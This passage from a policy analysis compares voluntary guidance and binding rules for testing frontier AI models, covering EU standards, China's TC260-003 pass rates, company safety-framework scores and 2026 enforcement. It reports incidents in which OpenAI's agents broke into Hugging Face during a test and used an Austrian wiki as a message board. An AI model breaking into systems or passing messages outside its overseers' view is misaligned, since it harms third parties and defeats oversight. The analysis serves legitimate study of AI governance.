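| Legal effect | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption | None until the Commission has assessed it | Presumption of conformity for the duties covered |
| Available for model testing under Article 55? | Yes | Yes | No such standard appears to exist yet |

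Suppose Tarn and a rival run identical tests, and the AI Office thinks the tests gave the model too little time. If Tarn had followed a harmonised standard that specified the time, the office would have to overcome the presumption that Tarn complied, whereas it could argue more directly that the rival's tests fell short of the state of the art if the rival had only signed the Code.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards on high-risk systems. These were originally due in spring 2025, but the organisations missed that date. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so in October 2025. The delays were a main reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The Commission's request did not cover tests of general-purpose models for systemic risk. The unfinished ISO/IEC specification on red-teaming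 would not fill that gap by itself, because an international standard creates no presumption of conformity until a European body adopts it and the Commission cites it.

### China's recommended standard

In China, a formally voluntary document can have considerable force. The country's binding Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't set the score a service needs.

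TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set the scores in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003, 2024). The committee told providers to assess themselves against these requirements when they register and to submit the results. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over this role on 1 November 2025 and largely keeps the earlier approach. The standard is only recommended, but a provider that ignores it may be unable to register, and without registration it can't lawfully offer the service to the public.

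TC260-003 sets these minimums:

| What the provider checks | Size of question bank | Random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
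| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The third test prevents a provider from passing the second by making its model refuse everything. The sample sizes are also reasonable. A service whose answers were acceptable only 88% of the time would have about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions. But the provider writes the question bank, and easy questions would make the tests uninformative. Officials can reduce this problem by asking their own questions, as the *Financial Times* reported they were already doing in 2024.

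These tests have little to do with the dangerous capabilities that concern NIST and UK AISI. Eight of the 31 risks involve violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, and nine involve discrimination. TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no question bank or pass rate for these abilities. China's enforceable numerical requirements therefore cover content controls but not these abilities, which are harder to measure.

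By the end of March 2025, China's internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services. For a company seeking registration, it makes little practical difference whether a standard is recommended or mandatory.

### The risks of turning advice into law

One danger is that lawmakers adopt a method before anyone knows whether it works. NIST's guides to misuse risk and benchmark testing are still drafts, but contracts and company frameworks can already cite them. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) notes that there is no shared way to measure whether developing standards achieves goals such as innovation and trust. She also expects that standards will often lag behind the technology's deployment, especially for generative AI. Fixed numbers are especially likely to go out of date. A bank of 2,000 questions could be ample for a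 simple chatbot but far too small for an agent with hundreds of tools.

Waiting for settled science would also be risky, since companies are releasing these models now. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by referring to the latest version of a guide, as Texas does, but that gives whoever edits the guide some control over the law. Slides for NIST's advisory committee list a White House instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, 2026). If NIST made similar changes to the companion profile, it would alter one of the conditions for Texas's safe harbour without a vote by the state's legislature. Texas limits this effect by also accepting other recognised frameworks.

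Industry influence is a second danger. Writing a standard takes years of meetings, which large companies can staff more easily than universities or consumer groups can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards. Companies also influence texts that governments write. GSA's June revision exempted trade secrets from its documentation demands and capped some of the contractors' costs.

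Companies should be allowed to draft standards, because their engineers know many of the ways tests fail, but someone else should decide whether to accept them. The Commission, for example, can refuse to cite an inadequate harmonised standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that US agencies set standards based partly on industry best practices and hold companies to them. NIST's "zero drafts" may also help smaller participants. NIST prepares an initial text, takes public comments and then submits it to a standards body, so the committee doesn't start with a dominant company's draft. But Lane warns that governments can use technical standards to protect their own markets.

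Third, people who write guidance may become too cautious once it has legal consequences. If a sentence from NIST could help a plaintiff win millions, companies will lobby against it, and the agency's own lawyers may want "should" changed to "may consider". This would hurt evaluators who want the best current advice. There is little direct evidence of such caution so far, and AI 800-2 still includes experimental methods, which it labels as emerging practices. Such labels can help avoid this problem, because a legislature or court can rely on established practices without relying on experimental ones.

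Lawmakers could start with binding requirements that are unlikely to become outdated. Whatever benchmark is in use, developers can reasonably be expected to keep test logs, identify the model version, state the uncertainty of their results and describe any departures from the plan. Lawmakers could leave the number of questions, the hours of red-teaming and the pass marks to guidance that experts can revise quickly.

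## Whether guidance and binding rules change what developers do

Giving guidance legal force is worthwhile only if it changes what developers do, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Most studies compare what companies promised with what they later published. This can reveal broken promises, but not whether a company that kept its promise would have done the same anyway.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

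In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, starting with internal and external red-teaming of their models. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

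The companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered all the risks the White House had listed. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with it.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two others met one, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

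A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. Some high scores also mean little. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their judgments, compared with about half if they had guessed at random. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so a single judgment separates Anthropic (80%) from Google (77%).

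The bigger problem is that the scores don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the first group had less to change. The only indicator about models' abilities that all 16 companies met was reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models.

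### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, eight of which had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies.

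*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Even on that lower count, three in ten signatories broke a promise that anyone could check online.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks that existed on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the typical company could have tripled its score by adopting provisions other companies had already written.

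Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in a similar order in both columns, but the scores aren't comparable. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard, whereas a company could earn a White House point with modest evidence. SaferAI's scores also depend on its having graded only the frameworks. It gives Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more of what companies do, gives Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. It also graded a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

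The gaps in the frameworks matter more than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its commitments. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

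xAI is the clearest case of a company that didn't do what it had said. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests. The final framework, which xAI published in August, had dropped the thresholds.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company follows its framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic examined the speed of the company's research in depth but did not audit the whole framework.

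The worst known testing accident also involved a high-scoring company. OpenAI came first in one study and second in the other, and in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. One accident proves little, and the companies with the most capable models have the most chances to cause one. Still, a good score on either scale doesn't show that a company tests safely.

### The September 2026 pledge

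The United States has since returned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

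| Layer | What each company promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Mostly failures, once a victim or the company discloses them |
| Internal team | To empower a team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Little beyond the company's word that the team exists |
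| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems get fixed | Whether the committee exists and who is on it, at least for companies listed on a stock exchange |

The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor but sets no test or threshold. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"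 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's place in the industry, and publicly verifiable, for example through a progress report after six months. The 2026 pledge falls short on all three. "Robust" controls could mean almost anything, Nvidia makes the same promises as OpenAI although it is mainly a chip company, and the pledge does not require a public report.

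The accord could still change what developers do. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, but this is true mainly of the technical controls. Oversight had more room to improve, since SaferAI gave seven of the 12 frameworks it graded a zero for internal audit.

A team with real authority might also have helped at OpenAI. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that staff concerns about model security went unheeded there months before the Hugging Face breach. The public learned of this from company emails that the newspaper had seen, and nothing in the pledge would make a similar case public.

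*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the joint commitment as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. Zuckerberg called the commitment "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and the commitment states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

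### Who signed the EU Code

Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's Code of Practice. According to Christoph, they include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, although SaferAI lists it among the companies that never published the framework they had promised in Seoul. The public may still not see Mistral's framework, but if the company has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office can now ask for it.

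From August 2025 the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission says that through these it received information and worked with providers to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. It gives no example of a provider adding a test or delaying a release, so outsiders cannot tell how much the dialogues achieved.

### Europe's first months of enforcement

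The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, who represents providers in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if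 it ignores that one.

Some leading developers got no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The chance of avoiding a request gives companies a reason to talk to the AI Office informally, but those conversations leave less of a record than a formal request would.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI confirmed its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall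 AI models" in extreme cases.

The incident report is probably the best evidence so far that the AI Act gives regulators information they would otherwise lack. It is weaker evidence that they get it promptly, because the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it.

The Hugging Face breach prompted a similar complaint. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. According to Euractiv, OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. A notice that arrives after the news does little to help an official decide whether other companies are in danger.

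A fine is probably some way off, since the rules for the AI Office's fining procedure were still a draft in October. Under the draft, the office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These terms allow for slow, careful cases, so a developer may have replaced a model several times before the Commission decides whether it was tested well enough.

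### California's first year

Under SB 53, the state could now sue a large developer for releasing a new frontier model without publishing its risk assessments, as xAI did with Grok 4 before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what else counts as a violation, and the vague wording of most frameworks will make violations harder to prove.

SB 53 has already come up in a private lawsuit. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball, who cites Wired, they allege that OpenAI violated California's computer-fraud law, and they point to SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The plaintiffs have to base their claim on another law because only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's own penalties. If the argument succeeds,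 SB 53 will have made it easier to hold a developer liable under other laws, even without proof that the developer violated SB 53.

### The case for guidance

Agencies and legislatures both act quickly when officials treat a subject as urgent, which weakens the argument that guidance is better because agencies can revise it quickly. American agencies published their incident practices about three months after the Hugging Face breach, faster than most legislatures could manage. But NIST's guide to misuse risk appears to have been a draft since January 2025, while New York replaced most of its RAISE Act within about three months of the governor's signature.

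Quick revision also makes it easier to lower a standard. SaferAI found that several companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, and xAI could drop its thresholds in one revision. NIST invites public comment before it changes a guide, but companies usually don't do this before changing their own policies. Quick revision is therefore a better argument for official guidance than for leaving companies to write their own rules.

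Supporters also argue that companies cooperate more when nobody compels them. The vice president made this case when the pledge came out, preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There is decent evidence for this argument. Two developers had testing agreements with the US government at the end of 2024, and five did by May 2026, though no law required it. Developers have also handed over models with the safeguards removed, which the AI Office might struggle to demand.

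This cooperation involved some pressure, since the White House publicly pushed Meta to join. Companies that can walk away can also bargain for weaker terms. According to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), Executive Order 14409 was a retreat from an earlier draft that had a much longer review period.

Legal powers don't appear to have ended cooperation in Europe. The AI Office was still in dialogue with leading developers after August, and ENISA got access to two of the most capable models. Companies may now word their answers more carefully, because a misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine. Nobody has measured whether they do, and more careful answers might be an improvement.

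The strongest argument for guidance is that the measurements are immature, so a benchmark or pass mark fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. But that is a poor reason to let a company skip testing, because a developer still learns more from an uncertain measurement than from none, as long as the developer reports the uncertainty.

### The case for binding rules

Voluntary schemes don't cover companies that choose not to take part, and those may well be the ones that test least. Even the Seoul signatories without frameworks had agreed to write them, whereas developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, so Meta, which didn't sign the Code, has the same testing duties as the companies that did.

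Binding rules have gaps too. California and New York exempt smaller developers from the fuller duties, and the European rules may not cover a model kept for internal use, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A law therefore constrains unwilling companies only if its drafters anticipated how companies could avoid it.

Competition is another reason for binding rules. Suppose that a proper uplift study would delay a release by six weeks. Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, would lose $30 million in sales if it followed voluntary guidance and waited alone. A rule that made both Tarn and its main rival wait would reduce that loss to $5 million, and Tarn's managers might even welcome it.

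Although the numbers are invented, the pressure they illustrate is real. Before the September pledge, several company heads had suggested slowing frontier development. A common rule can still favour large companies, which can more easily pay for lawyers and test engineers, and it does not apply to rivals outside its territory. The thresholds that exempt small developers reduce large companies' advantage but create some of the gaps described above.

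Binding rules also carry penalties, but whether a penalty deters a developer depends partly on its size. With $800 million in annual revenue, Tarn would take in the $1 million maximum penalty for an SB 53 violation in about 11 hours, and its maximum EU fine of $24 million in about 11 days. If the six-week study costs Tarn $30 million in sales, skipping it could be profitable under either law, even if Tarn were certain to be caught. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, customers' reactions, and the EU's power to take a model off the market, which would hurt Tarn far more than the fine.

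Companies did a fair amount of testing before any law required it, and no binding rule has yet demonstrably made a frontier developer run a better test. OpenAI had been under the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks for almost a year when its agents broke into Hugging Face, although the Commission couldn't enforce that duty until August 2026. The evidence therefore doesn't support the argument by Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, that legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers are the only way to reduce AI's harms.

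Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory policies. The same few companies are now subject to both, which makes it even harder to tell which kind changed their conduct.

### Requiring the test and leaving the method to guidance

Some of the disagreement goes away if the law requires testing and leaves the methods to guidance, as Article 55 of the AI Act already does. Voluntary schemes fail mostly when developers skip something entirely or do not publish it, and a legislature can correct that without knowing which benchmark is best, while the arguments for guidance are mainly about methods.

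This approach is weak because it depends on someone recognising a bad test. A company could run a cheap benchmark with little elicitation, write a long report and claim to have met its duty. Christoph warns that the European system could generate paperwork that satisfies the law without producing useful safety information. The AI Office's small staff makes that more likely.

Guidance can also help here, since an official who suspects a weak test can ask why the developer departed from a published method. But the official needs the full results and enough expertise to argue with the developer's engineers. A legislature that requires testing without paying for such people has mostly created a filing requirement. If officials have the results and expertise they need, dividing the work between binding rules and guidance is likely to work better than either a purely voluntary system or a statute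 full of benchmarks, though this conclusion rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go further than the September pledge, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

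| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

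The MONITOR Act would affect a developer most when it releases a model. Under the current American scheme, Tarn can publish a model even if the government's tests go badly. If Tarn needed approval, it would have to satisfy the regulator first. Delays would then become a serious problem, especially if the regulator had as few evaluators as the AI Office.

The SAFE AI Act deals more directly with what went wrong in 2026. Evaluators inside a company could notice agents reaching the internet during training, long before any release. The act's liability clause would give a victim such as Hugging Face a clearer claim than it has now. A developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to contain them, with or without guidance on how to do so. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed the act on 4 December 2026, they would not apply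 until June 2028.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to separating duties from methods, because it would let a regulator stop a dangerous model but would not write safety standards into federal law. Critics can fairly ask how a developer would know in advance what the regulator considers dangerous.

All three are unlikely to succeed for now. President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and in September Duball described Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force.
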